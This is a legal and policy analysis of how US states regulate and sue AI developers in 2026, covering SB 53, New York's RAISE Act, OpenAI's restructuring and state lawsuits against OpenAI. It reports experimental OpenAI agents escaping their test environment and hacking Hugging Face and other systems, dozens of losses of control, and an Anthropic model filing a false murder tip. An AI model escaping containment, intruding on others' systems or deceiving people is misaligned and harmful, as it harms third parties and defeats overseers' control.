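Consumer protection law covers almost any company that sells to the public. Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, cites a 2024 Texas investigation of a healthcare AI company over misleading claims about its product. But if a company uses a model only in its own laboratory, there are no customers to deceive, and a deception claim is weak if the company has disclosed the danger.

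States can also use rules that long predate AI. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, for practising medicine without a licence. One chatbot, Emilie, had claimed to be a psychiatrist and given a made-up Pennsylvania licence number, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke says the Pennsylvania Department of State brought the case, while Benesch says the attorney general did.

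Public nuisance law is more useful when the victims were never customers, such as the owners of a computer system that a model has broken into. A nuisance claim in New Mexico led to the order that Meta change its apps. But some courts refuse to extend nuisance law to products. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Nuisance law also works best against harm that has happened or is about to happen, so it is poorly suited to a small chance of a very large disaster.

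Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they deceived nobody. Injured people usually bring these cases, and courts are still deciding whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. To bring such a case, a state would generally need losses of its own, like the Medicaid bills in the tobacco cases, or a statute that lets it sue for its residents.

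Texas won a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta over face recognition under its biometric privacy statute, but it has since limited the statute's use against AI developers. The state's AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, exempts the training of AI models from the statute unless the purpose is to identify a particular person. If a company later uses the same face scans or voiceprints for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, the statute's penalties apply.

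### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

A charity has no shareholders who could sue if its directors misused its assets, so the state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. OpenAI began as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so to restructure its business it had to satisfy two Democratic attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California.

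They had a serious threat available. Public Citizen argued that under California law a nonprofit that no longer serves its purpose should be dissolved, and that another charity should receive the value of its assets, which it put in the billions of dollars. Neither attorney general went that far. In October 2025 they let the restructuring proceed on conditions, the main ones being:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them.
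- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, or stop the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can observe its board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not also be directors of the company.
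- The company must warn the state in advance of significant changes to its governance.

Bonta also obtained a commitment, unrelated to safety, that OpenAI would stay in California, which shows that officials who oversee a company may also want to keep it in their state.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware enforce their conditions on OpenAI themselves. California set out its terms in a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Delaware set out its terms in a statement of no objection. Because neither document is a consent judgment, either state would have to start a new case over a breach, and a later attorney general could relax the terms without a judge's approval.

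The committee's power to stop a release goes further than anything in the frontier AI laws, but the committee, not the attorneys general, decides whether to use it. Other states can't copy this approach with Anthropic or Google, because neither has ever been a charity.

### Laws written for frontier AI

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first of the three state laws on catastrophic risk. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers", and they must:

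- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
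- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their framework

The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves the developer to decide how strict to be. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter report with each model, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois passed its law in 2026 and added a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Texas's law covers AI in general and imposes no duties concerning catastrophic risk.

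| | California | New York | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 1 January 2026 |
| Who must comply | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Same as California | Same as California | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No reports required |
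| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $200,000, or $40,000 a day if it continues |
| Time to correct a violation | None | None | None reported | 60 days |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

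#### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

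The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

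Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing this narrower one. New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident, so a similar break-in would probably not count there either.

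OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

#### How the attorney general's role shrank

Early versions of both the California and New York laws gave the state attorney general a larger role. Under an earlier draft of California's SB 53, the attorney general would have run the incident reporting system and could have updated the definition of a large developer, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and leaves changes to the definition to the legislature. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and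 limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a second Assembly analysis.

New York made similar changes after the governor first signed the bill. The original RAISE Act let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety plans, but the final one sends safety reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, which left $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

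New York's attorney general and financial regulator both enforce the state's law, though Troutman Pepper Locke describes the regulator as its enforcer. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the attorney general sues for the large penalties. The regulator can fine companies $1,000 a day for failing to file ownership and contact details or to pay their share of its costs, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The regulator can also write rules, which neither state's attorney general can do under these laws.

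#### Texas's different approach

Greg Abbott, Texas's Republican governor, signed a Republican-sponsored AI bill in June 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law mostly bans intentionally harmful uses of AI. A company may not build or deploy a system that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or one meant to discriminate unlawfully, but a developer whose chatbot encourages suicide by accident does not violate this law.

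Texas's law also gives companies several ways to avoid liability. The attorney general can't seek penalties over systems that haven't been deployed, including experimental models. A company isn't liable for a violation it finds through its own testing. Before suing, the attorney general must give written notice and wait 60 days, and can't sue if the company fixes the problem in that time. Texas's general consumer protection law is better suited to misleading safety claims, because it doesn't require the state to prove that the company intended harm.

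The Texas legislature had no regular session in 2026 in which to amend the state's AI law. When Governor Greg Abbott signed it, he warned that if federal law prohibited state enforcement on AI, he would tell state agencies to protect their federal funding (Texas Legislature). California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The first complaint under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, the safety plan that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. At that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI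 had released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said in the model's safety report that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its own experts had found no such ability in this model, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

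OpenAI's reading may be what its staff had always meant, but it would have been more convincing if the company had published it before it had a model to release. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not a developer's failure to follow its framework, so the case would depend on what the framework required. If a court decided that OpenAI had effectively changed the framework, the company could point out that the law allows 30 days to publish and justify a change. The state might then be left with only a dispute over whether OpenAI had met that requirement.

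Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Its later announcements about OpenAI, including one about a subpoena in late September, concerned the Hugging Face break-in (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta also told an industry conference that month that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, in *Rob Bonta*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether his office rejected the Codex complaint after examining it, is still working on it, or set it aside.

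An attorney general often has good reasons not to discuss an investigation. But developers learn what a new law means mainly from how the state applies it, and so far they have learned only that a company can offer a disputed reading of its own framework without public consequence. A developer that concludes this has reason to write its next framework more vaguely.

### One elected office in each state

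Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so nobody else can seek them if that office chooses not to. New York and Illinois don't let private citizens sue over violations either. General consumer protection law depends less on one official, because if one attorney general refuses to sue, the other 50 still can.

This dependence will ease slightly as the newer laws take effect. A developer will probably write one framework for all three states, so failing to follow it could break New York's law from January 2027 and Illinois's from 2028, as well as California's. A clear breach would then go unpunished only if all three attorneys general declined to act. But all three are Democrats, so the extra enforcers add little protection against a party-wide change of mind, and these laws can't yet support a bipartisan coalition.

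State laws on frontier AI can draw support from both parties. California's SB 53 had two sponsors, both Democrats, and passed its final Senate vote 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). But Illinois's law passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (MeriTalk), so many Republicans must have voted for it. Republican-led states could probably pass similar laws if their legislators wanted to.

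A change of party is not the most likely way for enforcement to lapse. Voters last elected a Republican attorney general in California and New York in 1994, and in Illinois in 1998. A Democratic successor who cared less about AI, or more about keeping AI companies in the state, could stop enforcing California's SB 53 just as easily. The public might not notice, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires the state's yearly summaries to be anonymous. Watchdogs would still have the published frameworks and model reports, which the Midas Project used to make its complaint.

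An attorney general who wants to enforce these laws may lack staff who understand the evidence. To win the Codex case, for example, California would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI's tests for long-range autonomy were inadequate, or that the framework required the safeguards anyway. SB 53 came with no funding to hire experts. New York will charge large developers for the costs of its new office, which should let the office hire technical staff, but the office is only required to consider passing incident reports to the attorney general.

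Illinois addresses this problem best. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has followed its framework, and the attorney general will receive a redacted copy of the report. One weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

Private law firms are unlikely to fill the gap because the penalties are too small. At Iowa's rate of 25 percent, a firm that won one maximum penalty under SB 53 would earn $250,000, probably less than a contested trial would cost it. California would need 375 maximum penalties to match the New Mexico jury's verdict against Meta under consumer protection law, and one company is unlikely to publish that many defective documents. The money and the outside lawyers will therefore tend to go to consumer cases,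 which mostly concern harm to individual users.

SB 53 and consumer protection laws can support each other. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so California could sue over the same false safety claim under both SB 53 and its consumer protection law. Because developers must publish their frameworks, an attorney general in Iowa or Texas can also argue that a company that broke its published promises deceived the state's residents. A court might object that few people choose a chatbot because of a technical safety document, but that objection would be weaker if the company had repeated the promises in its advertising.

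## State actions against OpenAI in 2026

At least eleven states sued OpenAI in 2026. Nine had Republican attorneys general, while Arizona and California had Democratic ones. The states sued in their own courts, mostly under consumer protection and public nuisance law rather than the new frontier AI laws. Another group of 42 states, from both parties, opened a joint investigation. The groups overlap in membership and aims but don't act together.

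### From letters to Florida's lawsuit

Attorneys general from both parties began by sending joint letters. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies about chatbots that harm children, and in December a second letter from 42 demanded safety tests and warnings. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* lists the signatories of the second letter, three of them from US territories. The other 39 were 21 Republicans and 18 Democrats, almost exactly in proportion to the 28 Republicans and 23 Democrats then in office. Two Republican offices (Pennsylvania and West Virginia) and two Democratic ones (Massachusetts and New Jersey) led the group.

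In January 2026 Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI, accusing it of misleading the public about how safe its chatbots were for children. On 1 June Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, became the first state attorney general to sue OpenAI. He filed in Highlands County against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally, a few weeks before the company planned to go public, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

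Uthmeier argues in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it knew otherwise. He cites mass shooters whom the chatbot allegedly helped, users it allegedly encouraged towards suicide, and teenagers who came to depend on it. He also cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, with no warning that it makes mistakes. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, state prosecutors opened a separate criminal investigation the month before the complaint, after reading the chat logs of the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025.

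Florida's consumer protection statute supports three different claims:

- **Deception.** A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to that consumer's detriment.
- **Unconscionability.** The state has to show both an unfair process, such as take-it-or-leave-it terms, and unfair substance, such as missing safety features.
- **Unfairness.** Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of the federal children's privacy law, and that the breach is an unfair practice under Florida law.

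Uthmeier added claims that don't depend on the statute, including negligence and defective design. Under Florida's design theory, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. For the second test, he cited Altman's warnings that AI could cause human extinction as evidence of the risks.

Florida named Altman as a defendant because, it alleges, he chose which features to put into ChatGPT and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. The Purdue negotiations suggest why naming him could matter. The Sacklers' main aim was to end the claims against themselves, and they paid more each time that became harder. Altman may likewise care more about being released from claims than OpenAI's lawyers would about a fine. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users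 in the state are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million, or about 0.02 percent of the $850 billion valuation in the complaint.

The unfairness claim also shows how much Uthmeier wanted to stay in state court. The states that sued Meta in federal court enforced the children's privacy law directly, which Uthmeier expressly declined to do. The defence moved the case to federal court anyway, and by mid-July it was before Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September a federal judge there sent it back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

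On 12 June, 42 other states took a slower approach and issued a joint subpoena to OpenAI, in an investigation led by New York and California. Both lead states have Democratic attorneys general, but at least 18 of the 42 must have Republican ones, unless the count includes territories.

### The Hugging Face incident and the Republican letter

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models that should have stayed inside a test environment reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of its part only afterwards, from Hugging Face.

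On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to Altman about the break-in. Press releases list the group differently, but those who signed the letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) were the attorneys general of Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Texas and Utah. Utah's Derek Brown accused OpenAI of endangering his state, although he helps lead the AI task force on which the company sits.

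The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including any notes that its AI agents had left for future versions of themselves. They also told it not to punish staff who reported unlawful or harmful activities. The demand to preserve records has the most legal force of anything in the letter, because a court could penalize OpenAI for destroying them if the states later sued.

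They also demanded that OpenAI stop internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. This was the states' first joint demand about how OpenAI develops its models rather than how it sells them. A developer that stops such tests knows less about how dangerous its models are, and California's SB 53 relies on developers to make that kind of assessment. The exception for controlled testing reduces this conflict, though the 15 did not explain what OpenAI would have to show or who would judge it.

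Alabama went further on its own on 21 August, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation of OpenAI and Altman under the state's deceptive trade practices law and issued a subpoena. Marshall said he wanted to protect consumers while "striking the appropriate balance to foster innovation" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

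Uthmeier had already sued OpenAI, so he could ask a judge to order what the letter had only demanded. On 28 September he moved for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). He also wanted the court to restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, he cited an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian government health portal.

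The motion relies heavily on the AI industry's own warnings. Uthmeier quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that month, on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), he also cited an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees and called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". He argued that the defendants had publicly endorsed the order he was asking for.

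That argument is clever but only partly right, because a company can ask for rules that bind every developer without agreeing to an order that binds only itself. Slashdot reported that OpenAI had also just paused model training to build more safeguards, so it could tell the judge that there was no emergency. Uthmeier could reply that a company can end a voluntary pause at any time. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

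### The eight suits of 14 October

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day, each in a court of their own state and all through the same private counsel. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the effort as bipartisan, while Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes it as having a "notable partisan cast". The second description fits better because Arizona's Kris Mayes is the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general.

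The main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions, and helps users harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states say the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human feeling keep people using it, similar to the argument they had made about Instagram's features.

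The complaints also cover what OpenAI does before it releases a model. They describe an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some suits ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values.

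All of the eight states except Arizona and West Virginia had signed the August letter. Its two most populous signatories, Texas and Florida, were not part of the October group. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and Texas has sued the company since.

At least some of the eight probably also belong to the 42-state investigation, since a state can investigate with others and sue by itself, but it is unclear how many do. Five of them signed the December 2025 letter, including West Virginia as a leader, while Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska did not. If none of the eight had joined the investigation, and the 42 include no territories, only one other office in the country could have stayed out. At least one of Texas and Florida would then have had to join, although both often prefer to act alone.

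They had several reasons not to wait. The Meta coalition had taken almost two years to go from an investigation to a lawsuit, and Iowa had been arranging for contingency-fee counsel since April. With one firm drafting for everyone, adding a state took little extra work. The Meta settlement in August showed that such claims could bring in billions of dollars, and the federal judge's September decision in the Florida case made it more likely that similar suits would stay in state courts. Bird and Kobach, the attorneys general of Iowa and Kansas, also faced elections three weeks later. A suit that relies largely on published material, such as OpenAI's admissions about the break-in, doesn't have to wait for subpoena responses.

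### California's suit of 16 November

Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, was helping to lead the joint investigation when he sued OpenAI on his own. He named the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company as defendants, but not Altman. His complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack rather than with children, and it focuses mainly on the danger OpenAI's experiments pose to people who may never have used ChatGPT.

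Bonta alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards when it tested its models, and ignored signs that agents had got out of the test environment in the weeks before the attack. He also alleges that it broke its own policies while telling the public that it tested under strict control. The complaint's title cites the Unfair Competition Law, under which he accuses OpenAI of misleading people, and a section of the Civil Code on stopping public nuisances. The title doesn't cite SB 53, whose definition of a critical incident did not cover the July break-in.

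Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI defined a loss of control or how many tests it ran, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in October that it had found nothing close to the July attack, which could be true even if the count is right. But Bonta also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, outsiders can't judge how serious the incidents were because OpenAI withheld the details.

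This refusal probably explains part of the timing. A lawsuit lets a judge settle disputes over evidence, and a company that then withholds documents risks penalties. Bonta had also allowed OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier on safety conditions. The safety committee's power to block a model's release was of limited use against an accident involving unreleased models.

### The complaints compared

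| | Florida, 1 June | Eight states, 14 October | California, 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Republican | Seven Republicans, one Democrat | Democrat |
| Main claims | Consumer protection, negligence, defective design, public nuisance | Consumer protection; state privacy law in Montana; a count on agent testing in Iowa | Unfair competition, public nuisance |
| Facts relied on | Violence and suicides linked to ChatGPT, misleading advertising, children's data; rogue agents added in September | Harm to teenagers and adults, safety promises, children's data, rogue agents | Hugging Face, later intrusions, over 80 losses of control, resistance to subpoenas |
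| Remedies for the product | Damages, penalties, no data from young children without consent, minors off ChatGPT | Damages, penalties, data deletion, changes to ChatGPT | Penalties, an injunction |
| Limits on development | No new models without independent guardrails | In some suits, no self-improving models unless aligned with human values | Abatement of the danger from unsafe testing |

The differences matter most for people who were hurt without ever being customers. A consumer protection claim normally needs some link to what a company told consumers or how it treated them. Florida made that link in June by alleging that OpenAI falsely claimed to test ChatGPT adequately for safety. This covers a parent who trusted the claim but is an awkward fit for the break-in at Hugging Face. Public nuisance law fits the break-in better, and Bonta doesn't have to rely on predicted harm because the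 harm has already happened. He still has to persuade a judge that public nuisance, an old claim about shared harms, covers careless research. Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend nuisance law even to opioid sales.

### Could a court supervise AI development?

Courts often order companies to change products and advertisements. The new demands go further because they would limit what OpenAI may build, even if it never sold the result.

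The October demand on self-improving models would be the hardest to apply. A court order has to specify what would violate it, but there is no agreed test for whether a model shares human values, and no agreement on whose values should count. A judge who took the demand literally would impose a ban with no clear way to end it. "Self-improving" also has no clear boundary. Bonta describes the concern as AI models that build the next generation of models, but a developer whose engineers use AI to write training code could already be doing this to some extent.

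Florida's demand is easier to write into an order, since an outside expert could approve or reject a list of safeguards. The court would still have to choose the expert, and AI safety auditing is not yet an established profession. Illinois will face the same shortage of auditors when its audit requirement begins in 2028. The Meta settlement also required an independent auditor, but that auditor checks things that are much simpler to measure, such as whether a time limit works.

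California's theory seems the most likely to produce a lasting order, because the harm has already occurred and a judge could require specific precautions, such as continuous monitoring of tests and prompt notice to anyone whose systems an agent enters. Under such an order, OpenAI could still build self-improving models as long as it contained them. People who think the models themselves are the danger would find that inadequate, and Florida's motion comes closer to what they want.

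These orders would also differ in their effects outside Florida. OpenAI could bar minors from ChatGPT in Florida without changing the service in the other 49 states. But a county judge's order against developing new models would in practice apply to the whole company, because OpenAI's research is based in California and a halt to training can't be limited to Florida. States therefore have an unusually strong threat, though judges have a strong reason to hesitate before granting such an order.

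### How OpenAI has answered

OpenAI's public replies have been conciliatory. When Florida sued, a spokesperson mentioned families who had lost children and said OpenAI was "committed to getting this right", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. In October the company cited its parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections.

OpenAI's newer safeguards may help it in court. In August the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide, and Fortune notes that all the allegations in the October suits may predate it. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction looks mainly at what a company is doing now. OpenAI could still be penalized for earlier conduct, though, and Common Sense Media reported the week before the suits that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

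OpenAI is also likely to argue that ChatGPT's answers are speech. It has raised a First Amendment defence to a widow's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT helped the Florida State University gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. This defence could seriously hinder orders about what the chatbot may say, such as the restriction on first-person language that Florida has requested. It is weaker against claims that OpenAI's own advertising was false, and weakest against California's complaint, which mostly concerns what the company's agents did to other people's computers.

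Another argument is that broad statements about caring for safety are too vague to deceive anyone. Florida cites OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission", which a court might dismiss as ordinary corporate language. Bonta's case is stronger on this point because he alleges that OpenAI described secure test environments and close monitoring, which are factual claims that evidence can contradict.

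OpenAI has also said that it wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta made a similar appeal when it settled, and obtained terms that depend partly on its rivals. OpenAI may want terms like Meta's. The request is reasonable, since a rule that slows one developer lets the others catch up, but a settlement with OpenAI can't bind Google. Rules for the whole industry would require a law or a series of lawsuits.

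### What parallel enforcement adds

In parallel enforcement, Republican and Democratic attorneys general pursue the same company without acting together. The OpenAI cases mostly fit that description, but Arizona's suit and the 42-state investigation cross party lines.

The main benefit for the states is that no single defeat or friendly official can end the pressure. If a Florida judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, Bonta's nuisance claim is unaffected. If OpenAI won over one party's association, the other party's offices would still be suing. States can also benefit from each other's cases without coordinating. Once Bonta published the figure of 80 losses of control, any other state could use it as a lead. His complaint and Uthmeier's motion quote the same sentence about losing control of AI, though Bonta attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees.

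Separate cases also make it harder to reach one good settlement. In the Google search cases, one federal judge could try the two groups' suits together. State courts can't combine cases across states in this way, so at least ten of them may have to rule on similar claims and could disagree. OpenAI would have less reason to pay eight states a large settlement if it still faced California, Texas and Florida. It might prefer to settle early with the group that asks for the least and present those terms to the other states as the going rate. A generous payment with few limits on research would suit that plan.

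The equal-treatment clause in the Meta settlement offers some protection against a weak deal with OpenAI, because all eight October states and California signed the settlement. The claims about children's data, at least, look comparable to those Meta settled, so a weak deal could loosen Meta's terms too. Florida and Texas did not sign, so the clause does not constrain them. The clause also would not help with limits on AI development, which Meta's settlement doesn't cover.

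Republican and Democratic attorneys general have filed separately, but both want money, truthful safety claims, and some outside control over dangerous testing. They differ mainly in emphasis, and the 42-state investigation gives them a place to negotiate a common position. Bonta's decision to sue alone doesn't rule that out, since states in the Meta case also sued separately before they settled together.

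### Other developers

No state appears to have sued Anthropic, Google or SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, over how they test their models. But OpenAI was not the only company whose agents got out of control. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in total, and Uthmeier cited the report in his motion. In October, the press reported that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia.

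In November the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, which had earlier pressed Bonta over OpenAI's nonprofit status. One of their lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's Democratic attorney general when the state helped to lead the December 2025 letter. The nonprofits rely on the same California statute as Bonta, but unlike him they must show that they lost money or property through the unlawful practice, because they are private plaintiffs.

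Party is a poor explanation for why the states chose OpenAI. A wish to help Musk could explain why Republicans targeted OpenAI and not SpaceX, but not why they also left Google and Anthropic alone. Democrats, who have no reason to protect Musk, have not sued SpaceX over its testing either. Other explanations fit better. The states say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, so more users could be harmed and more parents complain. The Hugging Face attack was also unusually serious and became public in July, while the Philadelphia tip came to light only days before the October suits.

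Party explains more about who sued with whom. The August group was entirely Republican and the October group almost entirely so, although 18 Democrats had signed the December letter about much the same dangers. Shared counsel and habits of working together could produce that pattern without any disagreement over OpenAI. Anthropic may provide a test, because attorneys general in both parties have had the chance to act against it too. Bonta said in September that his office was looking closely at both companies, and Anthropic's incidents are now public. No attorney general appears to have sued Anthropic so far.

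## What happens to a case when an office changes party

Democrats will soon take over three of the Republican offices that sued OpenAI in October 2026. Voters removed Brenna Bird of Iowa and Kris Kobach of Kansas three weeks after they filed. Ken Paxton of Texas ran for the US Senate instead of seeking a new term, and lost. The incoming attorneys general can drop all three suits. Undoing a finished settlement would be much harder for them, and repealing a law would be hardest of all.

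### What a successor can end alone

The table lists forms of enforcement by how easily a new attorney general can end them, starting with the easiest.

| Form | What a successor can do alone | What needs someone else | How inaction empties it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Ignore it | Nothing | Nobody follows up the demands |
| Investigation | Close it or leave the joint group | Nothing | The legal deadline for suing passes |
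| Pending lawsuit | Drop it, in most cases | Sometimes the defendant's or the judge's agreement | The office settles cheaply or stops preparing for trial |
| Settlement contract | Overlook breaches | Changes need the company's agreement | Nobody checks compliance |
| Consent judgment | Overlook breaches | Changes need a judge's approval | Nobody tells the judge about a breach |
| Statute | Decline to enforce it, and often to defend it | Repeal needs the legislature | Companies break it without penalty |

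A letter doesn't bind the next attorney general. Six of the 15 Republicans who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 are leaving office. Democrats will succeed three of them, and Republicans will succeed the other three, in Alabama, Oklahoma and South Carolina. In *State Attorneys General Elections in 2026*, a guide for businesses, the law firm Foley lists those three seats as open and warns that new leadership often changes how willing an office is to pursue enforcement, even when the party stays the same.

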